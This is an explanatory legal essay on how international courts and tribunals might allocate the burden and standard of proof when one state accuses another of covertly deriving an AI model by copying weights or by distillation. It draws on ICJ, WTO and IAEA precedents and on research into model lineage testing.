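# Burden and standard of proof in international disputes over covert model derivation

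## What an accusing state has to prove, and before whom

Covert model derivation means secretly building one AI model from another, either by altering or merging the original's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves) or by training on its outputs. If a government restricts a model and then suspects that a company abroad has built a rival from it, the result can be a dispute between states. Such a dispute is awkward because the side that denies the charge also holds most of the evidence.

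No international court appears to have decided a case about covert model derivation. The nearest rules come from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, the World Trade Organization (WTO), and arms-control bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These rules apply to AI models only by analogy. American companies and officials already accuse Chinese developers of misusing American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents to describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on those models' output.

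In a hypothetical case, State A restricts who may copy, export or build on a model called M, which makes M a controlled model. A company in State B releases model N as an online service, so outsiders can query it but cannot inspect its internals. Experts in A test N and report a link to M. B denies any link and refuses access to N's weights and training records.

### How one model comes from another

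A developer fine-tunes a model by training its finished weights further on new data, such as legal documents or customer chats. This changes most of the weights only slightly.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually models that share a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the mainstream methods come down to something close to a weighted average. If the company in B merged M with another model X, then roughly

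$W_N \approx \alpha W_M + (1-\alpha) W_X$

where each $W$ stands for a model's weights and $\alpha$ is M's share of the mixture.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer (Sokhansanj 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Today the word also covers sending the teacher large numbers of prompts and training the student on the replies, or using the teacher to grade the student's work. The distiller needs only an account with access to the teacher, not a copy of it.

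Copied weights and copied outputs leave different traces because of how training starts. A developer who trains a model from scratch fills it with random numbers and then adjusts them. Two models with separate random starts end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design and learn from the same text, whereas a fine-tuned or merged model keeps much of its parent's numerical pattern. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses that pattern to test whether models share an ancestor. Under its definition, a student that starts from fresh weights is unrelated to its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction". So if B relented and let A's experts inspect N's weights, and they found no match, that would be good evidence against copying but no evidence against distillation.

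A match would also leave open whether N was derived from M. Thakur and Khoury's comparison gives the same score whether N came from M or M came from N, and one would also expect a high score if both companies had started from the same openly published model. A would need other records to establish the direction of derivation, such as dated copies of M from before N existed.

Without N's weights, State A has to work from N's behaviour. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for nearly the same situation, in which Alice has trained a model and Bob may be using a derivative of it. Language models memorize text from late in their training better than text from early on. If Alice shuffled her training data at random, a model developed independently of her training run should not tend to assign higher probabilities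 to her later texts than to her earlier ones. Alice therefore measures the probability Bob's model assigns to each text and checks whether the probabilities rise with her training order. The test suits State A because it requires only M's training records, which State A's own developer holds, and the ability to query N. However, the paper's query experiments used models fine-tuned from the original, so they do not settle what the test would detect after distillation.

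General resemblance between models is much weaker evidence of derivation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and its real derivative.

Much of the evidence of distillation lies outside the finished model. M's developer has logs of who sent which prompts, and the company in B has the data on which it trained N. The logs alone leave two gaps in the proof. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that when queries come through proxies and scattered accounts, it is hard to prove who acted, under which account and with what intent. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, says it is also hard to connect the extracted outputs to what the new model can do. Proof that somebody in B collected a million of M's answers would not by itself show that N was trained on them.

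### Four separate facts

Suppose A closes that gap. It has then established one fact out of three or four:

1. Model N derives from model M.
2. A rule of international law that binds B forbade this, or obliged B to prevent it.
3. The forbidden conduct is attributable to State B, and not merely to a company there.
4. B knew, if the rule makes knowledge part of the breach.

A lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another, is evidence only about derivation, and even there it supports a modest conclusion. Bin Adil and Aamir describe their tool's positive results as "statistically consistent with derivation" and never as an accusation.

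The other items come from the general law of state responsibility. The standard text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

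A's case would fail today for lack of a rule, because no treaty in force appears to restrict model derivation. Sokhansanj reviews only American legal tools, including computer-fraud law, trade-secret law and sanctions. One of them, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, was still a bill in mid-November 2026, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged its passage. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, treats the legality of distillation as depending on how the developer got access to the teacher and which contracts or statutes governed that access, both of which are questions for national courts.

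Under Article 3 of the Commission's text, an act is an international wrong only if it breaches an international obligation. A government's complaint does not turn a violation of national law or of a company's terms of service into such a breach. In the 1989 ELSI case, over Italy's requisition of a factory, the ICJ held that an act that is unlawful under national law may be "wholly innocent of violation of a treaty provision".

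Two existing rules come close to covering covert derivation. One is the requirement in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) that members protect trade secrets. Because this is a duty to provide legal protection, a complaint would be about B's laws and courts more than about whether N was derived from another model. The rule also suits stolen weights far better than distillation. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current American law, largely because anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary outputs.

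If B's agents broke into a computer in A and took M's weights, A's other possible argument is that the break-in itself violated its sovereignty. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, describes a camp led by France and the African Union that treats any unauthorized access as a violation, whatever its effects. Other states do not go so far. Even on the French view, A's claim would cover only the intrusion, and whether the company could go on offering N would be a separate question.

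The rest of the example therefore assumes an imaginary treaty that forbids A and B from deriving models from each other's controlled models.

**Attribution.** The company built N, and a private company's conduct is generally not attributable to the state. Article 8 makes an exception if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the instructions or control must relate to the conduct at issue. The leading case is the ICJ's 1986 judgment on the contras, the rebels whom the United States financed in Nicaragua. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support but did not attribute all of the contras' conduct to it, because heavy subsidies and general dependence did not amount to "effective control" of the operations in question.

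In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) apply this test to hackers and technology firms. They conclude that funding, tools, encouragement and toleration are not enough for attribution to a state. A minority would accept a looser test of "overall control", which an international criminal tribunal developed for organised armed groups in the Yugoslav wars, but Chen, Coco and colleagues consider it premature to call that the law for cyber operations.

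By analogy, showing that B subsidised the company's computing and praised N at its launch would help A little. Proof that a ministry ordered the company to distil M would help more. State ownership of the company is not enough either. The Commission cites a dispute in which a state-owned oil company's seizure of property was not attributable to the state, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

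Chen and colleagues also distinguish technical attribution, which uses forensic tools to trace an operation's origin and methods, from legal attribution, which assigns conduct to a state. A lineage test is a form of technical attribution, but it establishes less than most forensics because it compares two models and does not identify a person, let alone that person's superiors.

The treaty's wording could make A's case much easier to prove. States are responsible for omissions as well as actions. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and gave no warning. If the imaginary treaty obliged each party to stop companies on its territory from deriving models from controlled ones, B's own inaction would be the breach. A would then have to show that B failed to do what the treaty required, but would not need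 evidence that a ministry ordered the derivation.

The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent or knowledge; whether A must prove either depends on the rule B is accused of breaking. The Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group, while under other treaties it is enough that the state did the forbidden thing. Under a ban on "knowingly permitting" derivation, A would have to prove what B's officials knew, which could be hard even if everyone in the company knew. The company may not have known either, because it could have built N on a third firm's model without learning that the third firm had copied M. A lineage test might well correctly find the link between M and N even then.

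### Burden and standard

Weighing A's evidence against B's denial involves three legal terms that people often confuse. Suppose Anna says that her neighbour Ben borrowed her bicycle and broke it, and she wants him to pay.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not established. Anna bears it, so if the judge has heard all the evidence and still cannot tell who broke the bicycle, Ben pays nothing.

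The burden of producing evidence is the practical need to answer what the other side has shown, and it can move back and forth between the parties. Anna brings a witness who saw Ben riding the bicycle that afternoon. Ben has no duty to prove his innocence, but if he stays silent he will probably lose, so he produces a train ticket as evidence that he was in another town. The burden of producing evidence then returns to Anna, who has had the burden of proof throughout.

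The standard of proof is how certain the judge must be before treating a fact as established. If "more likely than not" is enough, Anna might win with her witness, even without the ticket. If the judge must be almost sure, one witness who saw the bicycle from across the street might not be enough, even if Ben doesn't answer.

If state A accuses state B of covertly deriving a model from one of A's, A has to prove it, but B holds the relevant records. Chen and colleagues find no single standard of proof across international courts and tribunals, so how much evidence A needs depends partly on where it brings the case.

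### Where the case could go

An international court or tribunal can take up a dispute between states only if all parties have validly consented, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC, 2023).

The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) lists three ways a state can consent to the Court's jurisdiction. It can accept jurisdiction in advance, towards any other state that has done the same. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counts seventy-five such states. The United States left the group in 1985, and because the arrangement is reciprocal, it can neither bring nor face a case this way. A state can also consent through a clause in a treaty, which covers disputes about that treaty, but there is no treaty on model derivation. Finally, two states can sign a special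 agreement after a dispute has begun, as the United States and Canada did in 1981 over a maritime boundary. An accused state that has just refused to show anyone the disputed model's weights has little reason to sign one.

The UN General Assembly or Security Council could ask the ICJ for a non-binding advisory opinion without B's agreement. The opinion might clarify whether existing law restricts model derivation, but it is a poor way to find out where N came from.

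Arbitration also requires consent, usually through an agreement that defines what the tribunal may decide. Its advantage is that the parties can choose the procedure. For example, A and B could agree to have a neutral expert examine N's weights in a sealed room and report only a yes or a no. If B worried more about exposing its company's secrets than about the expert's answer, arbitration might be the only forum it would accept.

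WTO members accept panels in advance by joining, so B could not block a case there by withholding consent. But A's claim would have to rest on one of the WTO's own agreements. In 1997, for example, a WTO panel found that American limits on Indian wool shirts violated the textiles agreement. B is more likely than A to bring a WTO case. Suppose A bans N or punishes the company, much as the United States threatened in July 2026 to sanction Chinese developers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). B could then challenge that measure, and A would try to justify it by claiming that N derives from M.

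The remaining possibility is a compliance body under the treaty itself, though none yet exists for AI models. The model is the IAEA, whose inspectors verify a state's nuclear material under a safeguards agreement, a treaty between the agency and that state. Such a body can have rights of access that no court has, and its members can act on its findings without a judgment. The Commission's articles leave the consequences of those findings to the organisation's founding treaty, so that treaty's drafters could set their own rules on proof and on refused access.

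If none of these forums is open, A is left to judge its own case. In Chen and colleagues' study, the European authors hold that the burden of proof in its technical sense applies only in proceedings before a third party, while their Chinese co-authors would also place it on the accusing state in bilateral disputes. Both groups see a danger in acting on a mistake. If A retaliates by suspending obligations it owes to B, and N turns out to have no connection with M, A may itself have broken international law.

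## Who carries the burden of proof

State A carries the burden of proof from the start if it finds a court that can hear its case. International courts expect each party to prove the facts it relies on, and State A alleges that model N derives from model M.

The ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) applies this rule to both the applicant (the state that brings the case) and the respondent. Argentina had sued Uruguay for authorising two pulp mills on the river between the two countries. It argued that the 1975 treaty governing the river reversed the burden of proof by calling for a precautionary approach, and also that the treaty placed the burden equally on both states. The Court rejected both arguments. It held that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden, and that nothing in the treaty placed the burden equally on both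 states.

A might argue similarly that because powerful models can do great damage, a state that hosts a suspicious model should have to prove that it was not covertly derived. *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, written after the 2012 Rio+20 summit, found that states asking international tribunals to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds had so far failed.

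In Pulp Mills, the ICJ added that a respondent should still co-operate by providing evidence in its possession that could help resolve the dispute. The Court may also call on either side for documents, even before the hearings begin, and it formally notes any refusal (Tomka and Proulx, 2015, *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court*). A has no such power. In an American lawsuit, one party can demand the other's files during discovery. The nearest ICJ equivalent is a rule that each side must file the documents it intends to use, which is little help to A if B doesn't intend to use the damaging ones.

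A duty to help with the evidence is easy to mistake for a burden of proof. When The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, it pointed to indicators of intent such as extreme brutality and sexual violence. Myanmar objected that this method would in practice force it to prove the absence of genocidal intent. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), written during the January hearings, rejects the objection because The Gambia kept the burden of proof throughout, and Myanmar only had to choose whether to answer the evidence or run a higher risk of losing. If Myanmar had stayed silent, the judges would still have had to decide whether The Gambia's evidence convinced them.

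The International Court of Justice (ICJ) condemned a state for genocide for the first time in November, when it ruled against Myanmar, according to *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). Only one of the 646 paragraphs in its judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) addresses the burden of proof, which suggests that the judges saw little to settle on that question.

By analogy, if A produces a strong lineage test and logs of suspicious queries to M, B would take a large risk by saying nothing, though it would not automatically lose.

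### Records a state ought to have

Ahmadou Sadio Diallo was a Guinean businessman in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), who had been trying to recover debts from the government and from companies it partly owned. The authorities arrested him in November 1995 and expelled him the following January. Guinea sued on his behalf.

Guinea complained that Congolese authorities had not told Diallo why he was under arrest, reviewed his detention every 48 hours as Congolese law required, or told him that he could contact his consulate. Guinea could hardly have produced evidence of these omissions, so the ICJ's *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010) relaxes the general rule. If a state accuses a public authority of denying someone a procedural guarantee, the Court will not usually make the state prove that negative, because an authority that followed the procedure can normally produce documents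 to show it. The DRC produced none and lost on all three points. In reply to a judge's question at the 2010 hearings, it asserted that officials had told Diallo about the consulate orally, but the Court rejected this claim because it came very late and nothing supported it.

The ICJ cautioned that a missing record does not always mean that the state skipped the step, since some duties normally produce written documents and others don't, and the time that has passed also matters. Guinea still had to prove its positive allegations, and some of them failed. It offered no evidence that guards had threatened to kill Diallo. It also had no evidence that the authorities had rearrested him on 14 January 1996, as it claimed, so the Court counted the second detention only from 25 January, the date the DRC admitted.

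How much this would help A depends on the terms of the imaginary treaty. "N derives from M" is a positive allegation, and A would still have to prove it under Diallo. But if the treaty also required each government to review large training runs before they began, A could allege that B never reviewed N's. That is a negative claim about an official procedure, and a court could fairly expect B to produce the review. A might win on that point without anyone establishing whether N derives from M.

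### When the Court did reverse the burden

In 2005 the ICJ held Uganda responsible for its military activities in the DRC, including its occupation of the eastern district of Ituri. The two states failed to agree on compensation, and the DRC returned to the Court asking for more than $11 billion. By then the events were some twenty years old and much of the evidence was gone. The DRC argued that Uganda could not fairly demand detailed proof of what happened in Ituri when its own occupation had led to the loss of the evidence.

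The ICJ's *Armed Activities* (2022) put the burden on Uganda for injuries in Ituri. Uganda would owe reparation for an injury there unless it showed that its failures as an occupying power had not caused that injury. Outside Ituri, the burden stayed with the DRC, even though the war had made facts hard to establish there too.

This is the best precedent A could cite, but it differs greatly from A's case. According to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*, the Court derived the burden from the particular obligation Uganda had broken. An occupying power's duty of vigilance requires it to try to prevent abuses by everyone in the territory, including rebels it does not control. The Court had also already found Uganda in breach of that duty, and it noted that establishing responsibility takes stronger proof than establishing the extent of the damage. A has not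 established B's responsibility for anything. If it did, it could invoke the 2022 judgment more persuasively when claiming compensation for its developer's lost customers. Even then, a government's authority over a domestic company differs considerably from a military occupation.

Yusuf (2022), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, thought the Court had gone too far even on Uganda's facts. He voted for the judgment reluctantly and objected to its "radical reversal" of the burden. Uganda had to prove a double negative, that an injury was *not* the result of its *failure* to act. That would have meant identifying each injury, tracing it to whoever was responsible and ruling out any link with Uganda's own conduct, in a territory it no longer held. Yusuf would have asked Uganda only to show what measures it had taken to prevent the injuries, which were positive facts within its control.

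Yusuf also noted that the Court barely applied its new rule. It recorded in two brief passages that Uganda had not disproved the injuries, without analysing what evidence Uganda should have brought. The Court awarded $325 million, less than three percent of the claim, so reversing the burden did not make up for the DRC's weak evidence.

Yusuf's main authority is the Corfu Channel case, in which the ICJ said that a state's control over its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But such a state cannot simply plead ignorance, and may have to explain how it used the means it had of finding out. By analogy, A could not make B prove its innocence merely by pointing out that a company in B built N, but B could not just reply that it knows nothing about the company. A court might ask which officials questioned the company and what they learned.

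### The WTO's method

The WTO's standard approach to the burden of proof comes from US – Wool Shirts and Blouses (1997). The United States had limited imports of Indian shirts under a clause of the textiles agreement that allowed temporary limits when a surge of imports seriously damaged a domestic industry. India argued that this clause was an exception to the normal rules, so the United States should have to prove that it met the conditions. The Appellate Body, which then heard appeals from WTO panels, disagreed. It regarded the clause as part of the agreement's basic bargain rather than as a defence, so India had to make the first showing, though it still won the case.

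The method works as follows:

1. The complaining state presents evidence and legal argument for every part of its claim. It needs a prima facie case, which means one strong enough that the panel must rule for it if the other side has no effective answer.
2. The responding state tries to rebut that case with evidence and argument of its own.
3. The panel weighs everything together and decides whether the complaining state has proved its claim.
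4. If the responding state relies on an exception, it has to make the prima facie case for that exception, and the complaining state gets the chance to rebut it.

The Appellate Body described the burden as shifting between the first and second steps, but only the burden of producing evidence shifts. The amount of evidence needed for a prima facie case varies with the measure and the rule at issue, so the Appellate Body set no fixed threshold that A could aim for.

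If the imaginary treaty borrowed this method, A would first present its lineage test, logs showing that accounts in B had collected M's answers, and any evidence it had that those answers were used to build N. If the panel thought this made a prima facie case, B would have to respond, perhaps with records of N's training data. The exchange would be similar before the ICJ, but the judges would not formally accept A's opening case and thereby oblige B to answer, so B would have to guess how convincing they found it.

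If A bans N and B complains to the WTO, A becomes the respondent. Because N is an online service, B would probably have to show that A had promised to admit such services and that the ban broke the promise. A might then rely on the exception for measures needed to enforce its own laws, including its law against deriving models from M. If so, A would have to prove the facts behind its defence, including that N was derived from M, even though it is the respondent.

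### Independent development, licences and national security

B will most likely answer that the company developed N independently, from a random start and on its own data. This is a denial of A's claim, because a model developed independently of M does not derive from M. B therefore doesn't have to prove independent development. It only has to leave the judges with enough doubt about derivation that A fails to prove its claim.

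An unsupported story may not create much doubt, however. In the Diallo case, the DRC claimed that it had released Diallo two days after his first arrest and rearrested him in January. Guinea relied on two documents, a note committing him to prison on 5 November and a release paper dated 10 January. The ICJ found it hard to understand why, if the DRC's account was true, no administrative document recorded the events in between. It concluded that the authorities had held him continuously for 66 days. If A has good evidence of the first and last steps, such as logs of the company harvesting M's outputs and a later model with M's peculiarities, a court could treat B's undocumented story of the steps in between the same way.

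A licence is different, because B could admit that N derives from M and still win by showing that M's developer allowed it. Who bears the burden depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty forbids derivation but makes an exception for licensed work, B would have to prove the licence. If it forbids "unlicensed derivation", the lack of a licence would arguably be part of what A must prove. A could probably do that easily by producing its developer's register of licences, and B would then have to produce a document in response. Cases would be harder if M had passed through a chain of companies, for example if B's company got M from a reseller that may not have had the right to pass it on. If B relies on the reseller's permission, B should probably have to prove it under the general rule.

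A state that invokes national security must usually justify doing so, though this too depends on the treaty's wording. Zaire had expelled Diallo without letting him contest the decision, which the relevant treaty allowed only for "compelling reasons of national security". The DRC, as Zaire had become, said it had such reasons but gave the Court no tangible evidence of them. The ICJ held that a state cannot decide for itself when it may set aside an important treaty guarantee. It must show that the reasons existed, or at least that it could reasonably have concluded they did. If the model treaty had a similar exception and B used it to defend the derivation of N, B would need some evidence of the threat it was responding to.

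The WTO's security exceptions are more generous. They cover action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel decided that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed, and that the invoking state must describe its security interest well enough to show that it is genuine. The United States maintains that panels cannot review such decisions. If B challenged A's ban on N, A could defend the ban as a response to an emergency without proving that N came from M.

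### If the training records are gone

Suppose B wants to show that N is independent of M, but the company has deleted its training logs. An expert comparison of the two models' weights would not rebut a charge of distillation. Staff could testify that they never used M, and invoices might show that the company bought enough computing power to train N from scratch. Neither would settle the matter, since a company can pay for a full training run and still train on another model's answers.

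Complete records would not entirely settle it either, because A could always suggest that somebody left a file off the list of what went into N. M's answers could also get in innocently. People post chatbot replies online, and a company that trains on scraped web pages will collect some of them without ever opening an account with M's developer. So if B had to prove that none of M's output reached N, it would probably lose even if its company had behaved perfectly. B could more realistically prove that the company never set out to collect M's output.

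Under the reasoning in Diallo, a court's ability to hold missing records against B depends on whether B had a duty that normally produces records. No general rule of international law appears to require governments to keep the training records of private AI developers, or to make the developers keep them. Diallo also concerned a public authority's own paperwork, while these logs belong to a company. The co-operation the ICJ expected in Pulp Mills covers evidence in the respondent's possession, which does not obviously include files a company deleted before anyone complained.

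The judges also cannot assume that the lost logs were incriminating. In Armed Activities, the ICJ repeated that it cannot presume that unavailable evidence would have supported one side's case, or even that the evidence existed. Courts may, however, draw inferences when a respondent still has its logs and refuses to show them.

A model treaty could require each party to make its large developers keep specified records for, say, five years. B could then no longer dismiss a gap in its developers' records, and a court applying Diallo could ask for them as the ICJ asked the DRC for proof that officials had reviewed a detention. Accusations made after that period could not rely on the records.

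### The argument for reversing the burden

The argument for making B prove its innocence is that B's side holds most of the evidence. An honest developer could clear up the matter with modest effort by opening its files, whereas A might spend years on forensic work and still not know. Keeping the burden on A also gives a company that plans to distil M a strong reason to keep no notes. The ICJ accepts that the general rule calls for flexibility when the respondent is better placed to establish certain facts. *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* (2011) adds a reason of principle from disputes over health and the environment, which is that procedural fairness can sometimes override accurate fact-finding.

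The objection to reversing the burden is that any accuser could then force any developer to open its files. N's weights and training methods may be the most valuable things its developer owns, and the accuser's own industry would benefit from seeing them. A could accuse B after every major release, with or without good grounds, and each time B would have to choose between revealing secrets and losing the case. The rule would apply to both states, so the developer of M would also have to open its files whenever B claimed that M derived from some Chinese, French or American model. A government that wants to protect its leading models therefore has reason to be wary of reversing the burden.

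Supporters of reversal can meet part of this objection by requiring a prima facie case first, which would stop bare accusations, and by having a neutral expert inspect the files without passing them on. But both safeguards also work under the ordinary rule. With them in place, a full reversal mainly adds that B loses whenever the files are missing or inconclusive. That seems fair if B had a duty to keep the files or helped to destroy them, much as the DRC argued about Uganda, but it is hard to justify if the company routinely deleted old logs to save storage space.

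Leaving the burden on A may also force it to reveal secrets. To run the best available test of N's behaviour, A's developer may have to disclose the order of M's training data, and some of A's evidence may come from spies. Tran (2018), in *The Law of Attribution*, describes this difficulty after Russia's hack of the Democratic National Committee in 2016. American intelligence agencies published a 25-page report blaming Russia but gave little detail about their evidence. They may have had legitimate reasons for withholding it, but the omission made it easier for people across the political spectrum to doubt them, and a Russian spokesman told the United States to produce some proof or stop talking about it. Still, A can decide what to reveal before it brings a case and can drop the case if it would have to reveal too much, a choice B would not have if the burden were reversed.

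Yusuf's narrower approach looks more workable than a full reversal of the burden. A would still carry the burden of proving derivation. If A made a credible case, B would have to establish specific positive facts about its own side, such as where N's training data came from, what B's officials asked the company, and what they did about the answers. B could do this without proving that nobody in the company ever used M.

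## How certain the court must be

The ICJ's Statute, the treaty that sets out how the Court works, contains no standard of proof. Article 53 comes closest. It requires the judges, when one side fails to appear, to satisfy themselves that the other side's claim is "well founded in fact and law", but it does not define how certain they must be.

The judges have filled the gap with wording of their own, which varies with what they are deciding. From the least demanding to the most, the main versions are:

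- For an emergency order early in a case, a state has to show that the rights it claims are plausible and that they face an urgent risk of irreparable harm.
- For the extent of the damage, after finding a state responsible, the Court can exceptionally award a sum "within the range of possibilities indicated by the evidence" (Armed Activities, 2022, para. 106).
- For ordinary disputed facts, it looks for "convincing evidence" (the Nicaragua case, 1986, para. 29), or sometimes just for "sufficient" evidence.
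- For a serious charge, it wants a high level of certainty that matches the seriousness.
- For a charge of exceptional gravity, it wants fully conclusive evidence.

The lowest level could matter to State A long before it can prove that model N derives from model M. The Gambia obtained an emergency order in January 2020, nearly seven years before it won its case, that required Myanmar, among other things, to preserve evidence. If the imaginary treaty gave the ICJ jurisdiction, A could likewise ask the court to order B to stop its company from deleting N's training records.

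### The Bosnian genocide case

The two highest levels of proof come from one judgment, which the International Court of Justice gave in February 2007. Bosnia and Herzegovina had sued in March 1993, during a war in which Bosnian Serb forces, with money and weapons from Belgrade, were killing and expelling Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims). The two sides disagreed about the standard of proof. Bosnia argued that the balance of probabilities should be enough because the claim was about a broken treaty. Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial.

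The Court adopted a standard closer to the one Serbia had argued for. Charges of "exceptional gravity" required evidence that was "fully conclusive", and the judges had to be "fully convinced" that genocide had occurred (para. 209). The same standard applied to attributing the killings to Serbia. The Court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" for the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide (para. 210).

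The higher standard defeated most of Bosnia's case. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed Bosniaks on a massive scale in many towns and detention camps, but found no conclusive proof that the killers in those places meant to destroy the group (para. 277). It was convinced of that intent only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb troops killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995 (para. 297). But Bosnia could not prove that the massacre was attributable to Serbia. Its fallback claim, that Serbia had been an accomplice, also failed. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army for years, but the Court did not consider it established "beyond any doubt" that the supplies continued after Serbia clearly knew genocide was coming (para. 422).

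Bosnia won its claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and good reason to fear a massacre, but it did not use that influence (para. 438). The punishment claim depended largely on whether Serbia had sheltered Ratko Mladić, the general whom the Yugoslavia tribunal had charged with the genocide. The judges relied on "plentiful, and mutually corroborative" information suggesting that he had spent long periods in Serbia (para. 448), which is much weaker than conclusive proof. They voted thirteen to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, and twelve to three that it had failed to prevent it.

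The lower standard only partly explains this, because the duty to prevent also has a mental element that was easier for Bosnia to prove. An accomplice has to know that genocide is under way or about to start, whereas for the duty to prevent it is enough that the state should have been aware of a serious danger of genocide (para. 432).

Bosnia also won less, because the Court refused compensation for the failure to prevent. It could not say with enough certainty that Serbian action would have averted the massacre (para. 462). State A could face the same problem. Even if it proved that B had never supervised the company that built N, to get compensation it would still have to show that supervision would have stopped the company. Determined engineers with a few hundred borrowed accounts might easily have evaded a ministry's supervision.

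### Croatia v. Serbia

In 2015 the Court found no genocide by either side in Croatia's case against Serbia over the war that began in 1991. It again required fully conclusive evidence (para. 178). It accepted that the Yugoslav army and Serb forces had killed and abused many ethnic Croats (para. 401), but not that they had intended to destroy the group, and it rejected Croatia's claim by fifteen votes to two. It unanimously rejected Serbia's counter-claim over Croatia's 1995 offensive against the Serbs of the Krajina region.

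The lower standard for prevention did not help Croatia, because Serbia could not be held responsible for failing to prevent a genocide that had not been proved (para. 441).

These two cases gave the standard its reputation for being hard to meet. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published six months before the judgment against Myanmar, called the Court's rules on evidence "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare". Bills (2023), in *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity*, objects that the Court stressed the gravity of the allegations and the stigma of a genocide finding without explaining why they call for such a high standard. Bills also thinks the Court may have applied the standard more rigidly in the two genocide cases than in earlier cases involving grave charges.

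In its 2005 Armed Activities judgment, the ICJ found that Ugandan troops had committed massive human rights violations in the DRC, based on "the coincidence of reports from credible sources" (para. 207). The court did not mention fully conclusive evidence in that passage, although killing and torturing civilians is among the gravest charges short of genocide.

### Judge Higgins's complaint

The court told Bosnia and Croatia which standard of proof they had failed to meet, but it did not tell the United States in the Oil Platforms case of 2003. American forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, and Iran sued. The United States said it had acted in self-defence after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*, so it had to prove that Iran was behind both attacks.

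The evidence on the mine was fairly strong. Searchers had found other mines in the same area with serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" (para. 71). Both sides in the war had been laying mines at the time. The Court also found the evidence on the missile insufficient (para. 61), and it never said what would have been sufficient.

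Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected to this in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges and lawyers agreed that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be in the evidence" (para. 33), but that beyond this the Court gave the parties very little idea of what might satisfy it. The Court preferred to keep its freedom to weigh evidence case by case. This freedom is convenient for judges, but a state has to decide what to spend on experts and which secrets to reveal before it knows how much proof the judges want.

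The Court, with Higgins presiding, set out two standards for genocide cases in 2007, but these did not settle the standard for other disputes. In Pulp Mills, an environmental case with no accusation of exceptional gravity, the Court rejected Argentina's pollution claim in 2010 partly because it saw "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to take proper care (para. 265). The judgment doesn't make clear whether the Court meant "conclusive" as a standard of proof. That uncertainty would make it hard for State A's lawyers to work out how much evidence to collect about N.

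### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts in Myanmar's Rakhine State. Myanmar's forces responded with what they called clearance operations. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide to the judgment, lists the main facts that the ICJ accepted: at least 10,000 people killed (para. 253), more than 700,000 driven into Bangladesh (para. 262) and about 392 villages wholly or partly destroyed (para. 272). Myanmar described the operations as counter-terrorism. The Gambia, a small West African country with no direct part in the events, sued Myanmar in November 2019.

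The ICJ gave judgment in the Myanmar genocide case on 19 November 2026, addressing the burden of proof in paragraph 79 and the standard in paragraph 80. According to Marko Milanovic's two-part analysis for EJIL: Talk!, *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the Court reaffirmed that proof of genocide must be fully conclusive and that the required certainty depends on the seriousness of the allegation, although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had invited it to take a different approach. Myanmar's lawyers had argued at the January hearings that the standard was effectively that of a criminal trial. Milanovic agrees that there was no practical difference between the two standards in the two earlier genocide cases.

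This time the applicant, The Gambia, met the standard. By nine votes to six, the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide, and it declared itself "fully convinced" of the intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population (para. 468). However, it held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act alleged, the imposition of measures to prevent births (para. 372).

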